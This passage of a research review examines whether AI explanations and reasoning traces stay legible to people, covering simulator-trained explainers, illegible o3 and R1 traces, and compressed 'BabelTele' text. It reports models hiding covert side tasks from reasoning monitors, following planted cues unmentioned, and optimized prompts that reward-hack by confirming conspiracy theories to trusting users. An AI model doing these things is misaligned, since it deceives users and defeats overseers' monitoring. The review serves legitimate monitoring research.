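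Automatic measures of good prose can't replace scoring by simulators or students. In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, Cedro and Martens (2026) found that tautological text with no explanatory content can match or beat real explanations on standard measures based on word frequency or the probability of the text.

Legibility also varies between people, and a single model reader can't capture that variation. In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to answer questions such as why leaves change colour for readers with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. Human raters who didn't know the intended level matched only about 50% of the explanations to it. They matched 79% of the explanations that the researchers had picked from websites, though these covered only 40 questions. Readers from the intended groups also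 found GPT-4's versions about 20% less suited to their needs. These explanations concern the world rather than a model's decisions, but explanations of decisions raise the same difficulty. A simulator that knows graduate-level law can use a legal rationale that a loan applicant could not follow.

### Training explanations on the score

So far, the mismatches between models and people come from explanations that nobody trained against a simulator. To find drift, we have to look at what changes once that training begins.

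Hase's group tried it in 2020, with an explainer and a T5 simulator that learned together. The explainer earned more when the simulator could predict its answer from the input and explanation together, and less when the explanation alone was enough:

reward = α · p(answer | input, explanation) − (1 − α) · p(answer | explanation)

Here *p* is the probability that the simulator gives to the explainer's answer, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The explainer also kept training on human explanations, which should have kept its language from changing much. The researchers tried two training methods with two explainers on two sets of questions, for eight runs in total. With the more stable method, only one of the four changes in the adjusted score was statistically significant, an improvement from −15.8 to −10.1.

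The overlap with human explanations, measured in BLEU, fell in all eight runs. The largest relative drop was about two thirds, from 6.3 to 2.2. In another run the overlap halved, from 19.4 to 9.8, and the adjusted score also got worse. The wording had clearly moved away from the human examples, though some of the fall may only reflect good paraphrases. Hase and colleagues suspected that this training would widen the gap between models and people, but they did not measure this, and their human tests covered only explanations from before the training.

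*Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) describes clearer evidence of a private code from earlier work. In 2020, Treviso and Martins, who both also worked on that paper, had trained an explainer to highlight words that would let a reader recover a classifier's decision. Sometimes the explainer learned to highlight only punctuation or very common words, and which ones it highlighted gave away the label. For example, a highlighted comma might stand for "positive" and a highlighted "the" for "negative". The model reader can recover the label from these highlights, but a person who takes them as reasons learns nothing. The training itself produced this code, so the problem is more than a poor proxy. The code is also easy to spot, because a comma is not a believable reason for a film review to be positive.

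*Learning to Scaffold* avoids this by combining such training with the student test. A student learns to imitate a classifier from the classifier's decisions and the explainer's highlights. The explainer is then adjusted in the direction that would have made the student more accurate on examples without highlights. The only thing that can be adjusted is how much weight the explainer gives each of the classifier's attention heads, which determine how strongly the model draws on each word. The film-review classifier had 48 heads.

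After studying 500 reviews with these highlights, students matched the classifier on 91.5% of new ones, compared with 81.7% without explanations and 84.8% with the best of five standard methods. The student and the explainer learned together, so part of this gain may be specific to the pair. But the highlights also came closer to what people had marked as reasons in other film reviews, although the explainer had never seen those marks. They scored 0.73, compared with 0.68 when all heads had equal weight, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

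Fernandes and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs, where the explanations mark regions of the image. Three volunteers ranked explanations from four methods by how well they matched the way a person would explain the decision, and the trained ones came first. The volunteers didn't use the explanations to predict anything, so the rankings are evidence that the explanations are plausible, not that they are useful. But training on a model's success did make the explanations more like human ones. The narrow format probably helped, because 48 adjustable weights leave little room for a code, much as a fixed list of concepts did for descriptions of neurons.

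### Training reasoning to be predictable

Hase and Potts give the writer far more freedom. They train a model so that its whole reasoning trace helps a fixed simulator predict what the model would have answered without a planted cue. A trace gets five times the usual weight if adding it changes the simulator's prediction from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the simulator at first detected 12% of the cases in which a cue changed the answer to a question about whether one sentence follows from another. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms in under 3% of the other cases. Asking a model for faithful reasoning, or letting it reason for longer, helped much less.

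The traces that Hase and Potts publish became easier for a person to use after training. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last doughnut and adds that they think it wasn't. Before training, the model calls the act minor and agrees, without giving the user's opinion as a reason. After training, it argues that eating the doughnut was wrong, then states that it will adjust its answer to match the user's view. In a sense this trace leaks, because it shows the simulator what the answer would have been if the user had given no opinion, but a human monitor would want to know that too.

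This plain language comes largely from a prompt that asks for clear English, rather than from the simulator's reward. When a trace fails the test, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it, with instructions to state the cue's influence directly, and the model then trains on the rewritten version. Hase and Potts also tried reinforcement learning without rewriting, which is a better test of the reward's own effect. This took more than ten hours to reach a score that rewriting reached in two, and it generalized less well to new cues. The average trace grew from 137 to 187 words, compared with 133 after rewriting. We can't tell from the extra length whether those traces became easier or harder for people to follow.

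The reward can also change the model's decisions instead of its explanations. A trace can correct the simulator only when the simulator would otherwise be wrong, which happens mostly when a cue has changed the model's answer. Hase and Potts found that giving traces that make this correction more than five times the usual weight can make the model follow cues more often. In another version of the experiment, the simulator predicted the model's answers to related questions that a language model had written. Average accuracy rose by only about two points, and on two of the four sets of questions the gain came entirely from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from the traces.

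Language models made all of these predictions, and people only read sample traces. Each experiment also appears to use the same simulator for training and testing, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to an independent reader. The published examples make a private code look unlikely, since a sentence like "I will defer to his judgment" means the same to anyone.

A reader can also be misled when the model doesn't mention a cue. Hase and Potts also trained a model on cues that argue against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect. They measured detection with a score that combines the share of influenced answers correctly identified as influenced and the share of uninfluenced answers correctly identified as uninfluenced. Training raised this score from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. Someone who has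 read many traces that admit to following a cue may assume that a trace with no such admission was not influenced, which would often be wrong for cues against an answer.

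## The readability of reasoning traces in trained reasoning models

Hase and Potts rewarded reasoning traces for helping a reader, whereas most developers mainly reward the final answer. Traces from released models provide evidence of how rewarding the final answer affects readability, but this evidence is hard to interpret because outsiders seldom know what else a developer did in training.

### Odd text in released models

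An early case is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its traces. It had learned to reason mainly from rewards for correct answers, and DeepSeek itself called the traces' readability poor. Sullivan and Koller are unsure whether such mixing counts as language drift, because bilingual people do it too. DeepSeek V3.2, a later model, sometimes writes the Chinese word for "at least" in the middle of an English argument. The word fits, but only a reader who knows both languages can follow the step.

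The traces of OpenAI's o3 are harder to explain, because they combine ordinary English words in ways that make no sense. One trace contains "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, describes a typical o3 trace on a hard science question as odd but readable at first and soon unreadable. Some words recur constantly, and on such questions "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text.

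GPT-5 sometimes wrote in a similar way. METR, an organization that tests the most capable models, published a fragment of its reasoning that includes "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", followed by the clear phrase "Now final code steps". Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that 0.55% of reasoning tokens in GPT-5.3-Codex, a later OpenAI model for programming, were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. Many of these foreign words made sense in context, but they were more common when the model was stuck repeating itself.

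Anthropic's models have had a better reputation for readable reasoning, though the company's recent reports qualify this a little. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes the model's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier Claude models. It is usually telegraphic or full of jargon, and on rare occasions almost completely illegible. Despite its denser reasoning, Mythos 5 was generally worse than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, at hiding its intentions from a monitor that reads the reasoning.

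Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model is among the best Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A model that can control its reasoning text could write in clear English and still leave out what a monitor needs to know.

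### Complaints about Claude's ordinary prose

Most public complaints in 2026 are about what Claude models write for users, not about their reasoning traces. The Daily Claude (2026), an independent newsletter, reported on August 20 that the loudest complaint on two Reddit forums was that developers could not read what Claude Opus 5 wrote. Anthropic released a "Concise" writing style the same day.

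Sullivan and Koller give an example of what users call Claudish: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." It means that only owners can merge. A programmer can work this out because "landing" a change is common slang for merging it, so the sentence is clipped jargon rather than a private code.

Other habits carry no information. In *Claudialect*, Jadhav (2026) describes an exchange from July 2025 in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, asked whether to delete some code. The user typed "Yes please", and the tool answered "You're absolutely right!" Jadhav argues that such phrases come from training and that only a new model gets rid of them.

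These habits may also spread between developers. In *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, cmart (2026) finds that GPT-5 and Gemma 4 write more normally, while Kimi K3 sounds like Claude, which cmart attributes to training on Claude's output. If that is right, a reader model from another company may have learned the writer model's habits, and so may be less independent than it looks.

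In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), Clark, Martin and Mahowald compared conversational text from leading models with paraphrases of it, and counted constructions known to slow readers down. The models overused rare word sequences, verbs made from nouns (such as "to gate"), inanimate subjects, and relative clauses that leave out "that" (as in "the file the tool changed"). The effects were smaller in essays and differed considerably between models.

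The three researchers blame training for mathematics, code and reasoning, which they say favours dense text over successful communication (reported in *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why*, Physics arXiv Blog, 2026). The counts fit that explanation but don't test it, because they don't compare the same model before and after such training.

### Fourteen models and one model judge

The most cited study of illegible traces is *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025). Jose collected traces from 14 reasoning models and had GPT-4o score each one for illegibility. The questions for DeepSeek-R1 came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems. Jose removed the answer options to make the questions harder.

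R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and stray foreign characters in their reasoning traces, but their final answers were perfectly coherent. Claude models' traces were notably more legible. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to write less legible traces, and traces became less legible as questions got harder.

Jose also tested whether the models needed the illegible text by cutting each trace off where its legibility fell below a threshold and making the model answer from what came before. Accuracy fell by 53%, which Jose took as a sign that the illegible parts contributed to the answers. Jose listed hidden writing, useless leftovers from training and other training artifacts as possible explanations for the illegible text.

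The R1 results depended on who hosted the model. DeepSeek publishes R1's weights, and various companies host their own copies. Nostalgebraist suspected that Jose had used a badly configured copy, because some faulty set-ups make R1 produce seemingly random tokens in both its reasoning and its final answers. Nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with a different host on 100 questions, three times each.

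| | Jose's host (Targon) | Second host (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from the second host scored above 5, while Jose's paper scored 29.4% of R1's traces above 7. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both hosts had compressed the model's weights to the same degree. The second host's better accuracy makes it unlikely that its copy was the damaged one.

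In a reply, Jose accepted that bad set-ups had contaminated the results and that the paper did not support some of its claims well. Jose thought the QwQ results were probably less sensitive to the host, but was not confident. DeepSeek's own remarks about R1-Zero don't depend on any outside host, so this problem doesn't affect them.

### What a legibility score measures

The rerun also shows that a model judge's illegibility scores can partly reflect the difficulty of the subject. Only three traces from the second host scored as high as 5. For one of these, GPT-4o cited chemical notation that might confuse readers who don't know it, though a chemist would have no trouble with it. Jose had also heard from others that the judge gave some high scores to legible reasoning that was hard to follow.

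*What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports similar problems with model judges. Different judges gave inconsistent scores to the same kind of text, and the scores might partly reflect Chinese words that made sense in context. The paper also reports difficulty reproducing illegible traces in open models.

The 0-to-4 scale of Emmons and colleagues is meant to avoid some of this, because it measures only whether a person could follow the text. They also have the judge rate coverage, meaning whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. To test their instructions for the judge, they deliberately damaged some traces and checked that the scores fell. That is a sensible first check, but it can't show that most people can follow a trace that scores 3. A judge might pass the test and still score text in the style of language models too high, because it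 has seen a lot of it, or score specialist notation too low.

A model judge's readability rating is weak evidence about the denser writing that Anthropic describes, because a capable model may easily follow text that a person finds hard. This hardly matters for gross failures such as "Ear illusions", which anyone can see is gibberish and which a judge is right to score low.

### Whether the odd text helps the model

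Developers could probably remove the odd text without making models worse if it did nothing, but if it helps models reason, making traces readable might hurt their performance.

Jose's 53% figure is the main evidence that illegible reasoning helps, but cutting a trace short also removes any readable reasoning after the cut. A fair comparison would require cutting readable traces at the same point and measuring how much accuracy drops. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* instead gave QwQ complete traces and measured how often it then answered correctly. Less legible traces led to more correct answers, but the difference disappeared after controlling for trace length.

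The R1 data suggest that the illegible text was worse than readable text would have been. On the questions where Jose's host produced the least legible traces, R1 was wrong 78% of the time with that host and 48% of the time with the second host. Jose replied that illegible reasoning, even if worse than readable reasoning, might still be better than none, and nostalgebraist agreed that the rerun had not tested this. In another of Jose's experiments, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, legibility and correctness were barely related overall.

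Some researchers doubt that models use even the orderly kinds of shorthand for efficiency. DeepSeek rewards V3.2 slightly less for longer traces, and the model's writing becomes clipped as it works through a long logic puzzle. In puzzles where each event has an animal's name, for example, it shortens "dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one. One passage in this shorthand used 92 tokens, but the same passage with the words written out in full used 89.

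V3.2 also sometimes makes the mistakes people make when typing Chinese phonetically, such as choosing a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one. The doubters conclude that the model is imitating the hasty notes of human problem-solvers rather than inventing a more efficient language. Their argument is persuasive for text that a patient person can decode, but it doesn't explain "disclaim disclaim synergy", which doesn't resemble human notes.

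Two separate changes seem to have made o3's reasoning traces harder to read. The repetition seems to come mostly from safety training, which took place after the model had learned to reason, and it probably contributes little to the answer. Traces from before safety training are much less repetitive, but some words in them had already taken on new meanings. A monitor could skip the repeated passages, but the new meanings are harder to handle because the words may look normal.

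Unreadable reasoning that still helps a model also seems hard to produce on purpose, since a small model rewarded for it found none.

### One developer's habit or a general tendency

The strangest text comes almost entirely from OpenAI's models. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use some of the same peculiar words as o3, and the three may share a base model, or the later two may have been trained on o3's traces. Doubters therefore count them as one case rather than three. They also point out that models from Google, xAI, Alibaba and several other Chinese developers produce traces much closer to ordinary English, even though some of these models are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. They conclude that o3's language was an accident of how OpenAI trained it.

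Nobody outside these companies knows whether they trained the traces to be readable, so a readable trace is weak evidence about the effect of rewarding only the final answer. Anthropic, for example, has said that it directly rewarded the reasoning text of its Claude models until recently. It stopped with Claude 4.5, but newer models still began by imitating traces from older ones. DeepSeek also took steps to make R1 more readable than R1-Zero. Claude's good scores in Jose's study therefore show that traces can stay legible in a very capable model, but not that they stay legible without training that encourages it.

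However, if readable traces always suggest hidden training for readability, no observation of a released model could count against drift. Both sides could cite the denser traces of Mythos 5 as support. The traces might be denser because Anthropic had removed a pressure toward readability and its effect was slowly fading. But Mythos 5 was also the most capable model Anthropic had trained at that point, and harder work may call for more jargon.

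These observations suggest that reasoning traces becoming gibberish is avoidable, and perhaps unusual. A milder shift toward terse, specialized writing is more likely to be general, because it appears in models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic.

This doesn't mean that the text suits models in general. When o3's odd words appear in an ordinary prompt, models seem to have trouble interpreting them, although a model may process its own reasoning differently from a user's message. But models can read some text that people can't. Sullivan and Koller cite Zhu and colleagues (2026), who used only prompts to get models to compress text until people couldn't read it, with little loss for model readers.

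### A controlled comparison on small models

Released models differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to show what reinforcement learning does to a trace. Sullivan and Koller, whose theorems allow unlimited drift under a reward for the final answer, also ran an experiment in which they controlled the training. They trained three small base models, Llama and Gemma with about 1 billion parameters each and Qwen with 1.5 billion, on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They trained each model in two ways, by reinforcement learning on the final answer and by imitation of written solutions, and repeated each combination with five random seeds, for 30 runs in total.

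To measure legibility, they cut each trace at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three other small models, which had no part in the training, then read each partial trace without the question and guessed which answer it was leading to. A guess counted as right if it matched the trained model's final answer, even if that answer was wrong.

Sullivan and Koller then replaced these outside readers with copies of the writer, trained in the same way from other seeds. The last two columns of the table give the difference between the two kinds of training, summed over the cutting points. A negative number means traces were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation.

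| Model | Correct before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation | Legibility to outside models | Legibility to sibling copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Before training, Qwen could already solve most of the problems it solved afterward, and it mainly had to learn to stop writing once it had given an answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn something new. Sullivan and Koller see this as support for their hypothesis that drift accompanies learning on new tasks. With only three models, the result could also reflect some other difference between Qwen and the other two.

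If reinforcement learning pushed traces toward wording that suits models in general, sibling copies with the same training should have read each other's traces well. For Llama and Gemma, they did worse than the copies trained by imitation, which suggests that each run drifted in its own direction. A developer could not count on a sibling copy to monitor such traces.

The sibling results could simply reflect the readers' mathematical ability, because the readers are the trained models themselves. In each row, the copies read each other better under whichever kind of training made them better at mathematics. Sullivan and Koller partly addressed this by comparing versions with matching accuracy, and the signs stayed the same (−0.15, −0.14 and +0.39).

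A more serious limitation is that the experiment compares two kinds of training rather than the same model before and after one of them. The written solutions in GSM8K are short and tidy, so imitating them may have made traces easier to follow, while reinforcement learning left traces much as they were. Some of the apparent drift may also be error. In one published example, Llama mixes up the price of a dog and the price of grooming it. Sullivan and Koller treat this as a change in what the words refer to, but the model gets 77% of the problems wrong, so this may be an ordinary mistake.

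They acknowledge that none of the traces became as illegible as the GPT-5 fragment. The readers were models with at most about 1 billion parameters, and a person might have coped better or worse with a trace that the models couldn't follow.

### Whether weaker models can use a stronger model's trace

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, used larger models and a different measure. They gave 12 open reasoning models problems from competition mathematics, graduate science and law-school entrance tests, which produced 84,396 traces. Two much weaker models, called students here, then saw the first part of a trace and had to finish the problem. Roytburg and colleagues call the result transfer utility:

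U = (1/|X|) Σ μ(x)

Here μ(x) is the students' average accuracy after seeing the first x percent of a correct trace, and X is the set of percentages tested, from 2 to 100. Suppose students reach 20% accuracy after a quarter of a trace, 40% after half, 60% after three quarters and 80% at the end. The trace's score is the average over these four points, 50%. If accuracy instead stays at 20% through the first three quarters and reaches 80% only at the end, the score is 35%, because the earlier parts of the trace help the students less.

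The comparison uses only problems that all the larger models solved, so no writer has the advantage of easier problems. Ranks run from 1 (best) to 12.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility | Rank for shortness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
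| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the most accurate models write the least useful traces, and report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility. The models' ranks only modestly support this. GPT-OSS-120B fits the pattern, but two of the four most accurate models are among the three whose traces help students most. Across the overall ranks of all 12 models, the correlation is only about −0.17, which is too small to distinguish from zero with so few models. Length has a much clearer effect, since long traces tend to help students and short ones tend not to. Some of this effect could come from traces that state the answer early, but cutting everything after the answer first appeared produced similar rankings.

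R1 and QwQ, two of the models whose traces Jose found illegible, did well here. This fits the suspicion that a faulty host caused much of R1's gibberish, but it isn't conclusive, because every model could solve these problems and Jose found the worst traces on harder ones.

The researchers then asked weak models to judge whether a trace was correct, which is closer to what a monitor does. On the mathematics problems, traces from models with higher transfer utility led to fewer false alarms. The rank correlation with precision (the share of flagged traces that really were wrong) was 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones, though the latter fell to 0.48 after controlling for length. On the law-school problems, higher transfer utility was associated with fewer false alarms but not with more errors caught. On the science questions, it had no effect beyond what length explained, probably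 because the weak models didn't know enough science to check the claims.

Roytburg and colleagues tested three reward models and found that they neither rewarded nor penalised this kind of legibility. A reward model is a network that developers use in training to score responses, usually after it has learned from comparisons in which people preferred one response to another. The three reward models scored traces from 1,761 problems that all 12 models had answered correctly. The correlation between a trace's score and its transfer utility was close to zero, between −0.09 and +0.02. Adding one of these reward models to training would probably not keep traces usable for weaker readers unless it also scored legibility directly.

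The student models came from different families than most of the models that wrote the traces and had not trained with any of them, so a private code would not have helped them. But because the students are still language models, a trace could score well by repeating itself in a way that helps a small model and tires a human reader. OpenReasoning-32B, which ranked second for transfer utility, averaged 5,716 tokens per trace, more than eight times as many as Gemma-3-12B.

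## The same text given to human and model readers

Roytburg and colleagues measured how much a trace helps weaker models, but a trace that helps a small model may not help a person. A direct test would give both kinds of reader the same text and questions. Very few researchers have done this with text from current language models. Most studies that come close test only people or only models, so we have to compare results across separate studies.

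### Text compressed for a model

*Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison of human and model readers. The researchers had models shorten documents for other models to read, and call the result BabelTele. It mixes abbreviations, mathematical symbols, emoji and words from several languages. In one example, a long court judgment about the sale of a flat shrinks to about half a page, in which π is the buyer who sued, Δ is the other side and a house emoji is the flat. Some of this shorthand is borrowed from people, since American lawyers also use π for plaintiff and Δ for defendant, but hardly anyone knows all the kinds of shorthand that BabelTele uses.

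Zhu and colleagues took ten long passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark, with three questions on each. Every question had four options, so a guess is right 25% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro compressed the passages. Paid university students then answered the questions from either the original or the BabelTele version, and so did Gemini. The paper shows the scores only in a chart. arxiviq, a newsletter that summarized the paper under the same title, gives these values:

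| Reader | Original text | BabelTele |
|---|---|---|
| University students | 56.1% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 98.7% |

With BabelTele, the university students kept only about a third of their advantage over guessing. They also rated it as harder to read, so they presumably knew they were struggling to understand it, rather than misreading it without noticing.

The test is small, and the appendix doesn't give the number of participants or the languages they could read, which matters because the text switches between English and Chinese. The participants also missed nearly half the questions when they had the original passages. Gemini's apparent improvement is probably noise, because on a larger set of 214 questions from the same benchmark, its accuracy fell from 97.2% with the full text to 88.3% with its own BabelTele.

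The paper's main result is 99.5% fidelity at 27.9% of the original length. Fidelity is a model's accuracy with the compressed text divided by its accuracy with the full text. This result is close to a best case, because results varied widely depending on which model compressed the text. The table gives accuracy on the 214 questions for four of the six models tested.

| Reader | Full text | Compressed by GPT-5.4 | Compressed by Claude | Compressed by Gemini | Compressed by Kimi |
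|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.4% | 92.5% | 90.7% | 83.2% | 70.6% |
| Claude | 94.9% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 84.1% | 76.6% |
| Gemini | 97.2% | 93.5% | 93.0% | 88.3% | 77.1% |
| Kimi | 93.0% | 89.3% | 90.2% | 79.1% | 68.7% |

Kimi scored 68.7% with its own text and about 90% with text from GPT-5.4 or Claude, though it should have done best with its own if each model had its own dialect. The writer mattered much more than the reader, which suggests that most of the losses come from information that the writer dropped. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 also compressed least of all the models. Five Qwen models lost between 11 and 15 points when reading Gemini's text, with no trend by size.

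Most models can read BabelTele, so it isn't a private code, but people can't read it. The usual check for private codes, which tests whether an independent model can understand the text, would miss this problem. Only a test with human readers would reveal it.

The models were prompted to write this way, so the results don't show that they would do so unprompted. The default prompt tells the model that its audience is another language model rather than a human, and that it should ignore the grammar of any single language. Several variants tell it to abandon human readability completely. Zhu and colleagues describe the models as producing opaque text spontaneously once readability stops being a default constraint, but their default prompt does more than remove that constraint, since it suggests emoji, logical symbols and a mixture of languages. The experiment does show that models can read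 text that people can't, and that a model can write such text without being trained to.

An ordinary KL penalty would probably discourage text like BabelTele during training. Under Llama-3-8B, a small model, perplexity was 9.6 for the original passages, 11.3 for natural-language summaries of them, and 176.6 for BabelTele. BabelTele therefore carried about 4.2 more bits of surprise per token than the originals.

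It is also unclear how much models gain from text like this, other than having less to read. DeepSeek used an average of 473 tokens of reasoning per question with the full text and 2,493 with Kimi's compressed version. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) found that compressing a model's input raised costs and lowered accuracy across models and datasets. *Telegraph English* (2026) rewrites documents in a symbolic shorthand, and every model was less accurate with the shorthand than with the original text on every task. In one legal clause, the shorthand turned a deadline of "30 calendar days" after notice into "30D-AFTER-NOTICE". A model then couldn't tell whether the deadline was in calendar or business days, and a lawyer couldn't have either.

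### Prompts that a search found and prompts that a model wrote

A prompt is text written for a model, and researchers can optimize one by keeping the changes that improve the model's output. The model stays fixed, so this resembles training a writer against a fixed reader.

*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) found that many ordinary prompts have an unreadable counterpart that a model can parse. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) describes how researchers find these strings by using the model's gradients to choose tokens that make a desired output more probable. The search does not favour English. Prompts found with one model also work to some degree on others, including much larger ones.

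*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) went further and trained models on gibberish. It replaced each instruction in a small, high-quality collection of instructions and model answers with an unnatural version found by search. Models trained on these versions won 49.8% of comparisons against models trained on the originals for Llama-3-8B, 47.1% for Gemma-2-9B and 52.2% for Llama-3-70B, where 50% is a tie. The paper attributes this to models filtering out irrelevant tokens and inferring the meaning from the relevant ones. If so, these strings are closer to the scrambled captions of Wei and colleagues than to "Roman emperors", because the useful words keep roughly their usual senses and the rest is noise.

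Prompts optimized by a language model look quite different. In 2026, researchers used GEPA, a method in which a language model repeatedly revises a prompt to raise a reward, on three tasks whose rewards they had deliberately made easy to exploit. One task rewarded a chatbot for agreeing with the false beliefs of trusting users but not with those of sceptical ones. The optimized prompt openly instructed the chatbot to check its record of past conversations for signs of trust or scepticism, then confirm the conspiracy theory to trusting users and deny it on scientific grounds to sceptical ones.

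None of the prompts in these experiments was completely uninterpretable. Most prompts that led to frequent exploitation also described the exploitation, and did so more consistently than the reasoning traces of models that had learned similar behaviour through reinforcement learning. However, on two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did.

The researchers had a language model find the instructions describing the exploit and delete them from the prompts, but in a few cases the remaining text still indirectly caused some of the exploit. Someone who read only the cleaned prompt would probably have misread it as harmless.

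Gradient search and GEPA differ in several ways at once. Gradient search changes individual tokens, considers a vast number of strings and does not favor prose, whereas GEPA uses a fluent model to write a few large revisions. The results fit the theory of Shenfeld and colleagues, since a language model would almost never write one of the gibberish strings by itself.

This weakens the case for a fixed reader as a safeguard. A fixed reader can't learn new meanings, but it already responds to a great deal of text that people can't read. The text seems to stay in English because of the writer's habits and a search method that preserves them. BabelTele shows that these habits are easy to override, since a fluent writer abandoned ordinary prose as soon as a prompt told it to. An experiment that gave a fluent writer far more revisions, or a strict length limit, would help separate the effect of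 the writer from that of the search.

### Traces that are hard work for people

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared how well different reasoning traces train small models with how easily people can follow them. They trained four small models to answer questions about which events in a person's life overlapped in time, given a short list of facts. Each correct answer in the training data came with one of four kinds of trace: DeepSeek-R1's own traces, summaries of those traces in under 100 words, explanations written after the answer, or correct traces that a program had built from the relevant facts.

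They then recruited 100 people online, 25 for each kind of trace. (The paper's introduction says 125 people in five groups.) Each person rated five examples on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | R1 traces | Summaries | Later explanations | Program-built traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I could follow each step" | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Consistent with the given facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
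| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| Use in training small models | Best for three of the four | In between | In between | Among the worst |

Three of the four models learned most from R1's traces, which human readers rated lowest. Those readers rated the program's traces clearest, but the models learned little from them. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces to improve models and write separate explanations for people.

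These are ratings, not comprehension test results, so they have no chance level and can't show whether anyone misunderstood. People found the traces tiring, but R1's score for being easy to follow is above the middle of the scale, so on the whole they didn't say they couldn't follow them.

Length could account for much of both results. R1's traces are verbose, which tires people but gives a model more text to learn from and more room to work before it answers. Roytburg and colleagues also found that longer traces tended to help weaker models. To test whether readability itself makes traces less useful for training, researchers would have to rewrite R1's traces in clearer English at the same length and train on those. Learning from a trace also differs from reading one, because the trained model later writes its own traces without access to R1's.

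*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) suggests some reasons traces are tiring to read. Participants looking for errors in a model's reasoning complained that the traces were long and repetitive and had no summary. They lost track of which premises led to which conclusions when a trace branched or included corrections. Some turned to web searches and their own knowledge to check individual steps. These problems concern organization more than wording, so a sentence-by-sentence legibility score could miss them.

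### What people take a trace to mean

A reasoning trace can be easy to read and still mislead people about how the model used it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with simple school mathematics problems, which the models always solved and educated adults can easily follow.

They first measured which sentences in a trace affected later ones. For each sentence, they deleted one earlier sentence, kept everything else, and had the model write the later sentence again. The model always chose its most probable next token, so any difference came from the deletion. Another model rated the similarity of the old and new versions from 0 to 10. A rating of 2 or less meant the deleted sentence had mattered, and 8 or more meant it hadn't.

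Levy and colleagues turned the results into 50 questions. Each question showed part of a trace and asked which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would change a given later sentence. Participants also saw how the changed sentence would begin. Each question had exactly one right answer, so chance accuracy was 25%. The 80 participants were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, and the best scorers earned a bonus.

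On average they got 29.0% right, and nobody got more than 48%. Neither a technical background nor taking longer over a question helped. On half of the questions, at least 50% of people chose the same answer, so they often shared a view of how the trace worked. That shared answer was right on only 40% of these questions according to the main text (the abstract gives 42%). That is 10 out of 25, which isn't clearly better than guessing.

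Those 15 questions are the best evidence of misreading in any of these studies. People who can't make sense of a text should spread their guesses across the answers, so when half the readers choose the same wrong sentence, they have taken a specific but mistaken meaning from the text.

People scored 37.8% on traces from DeepSeek-R1 but 20.9% on those from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The Qwen score is below chance, which suggests that those traces misled people, as would be expected if people misread them. But the averages imply that there were only about 26 Qwen questions, so a few unusually misleading ones could have pulled the score below chance.

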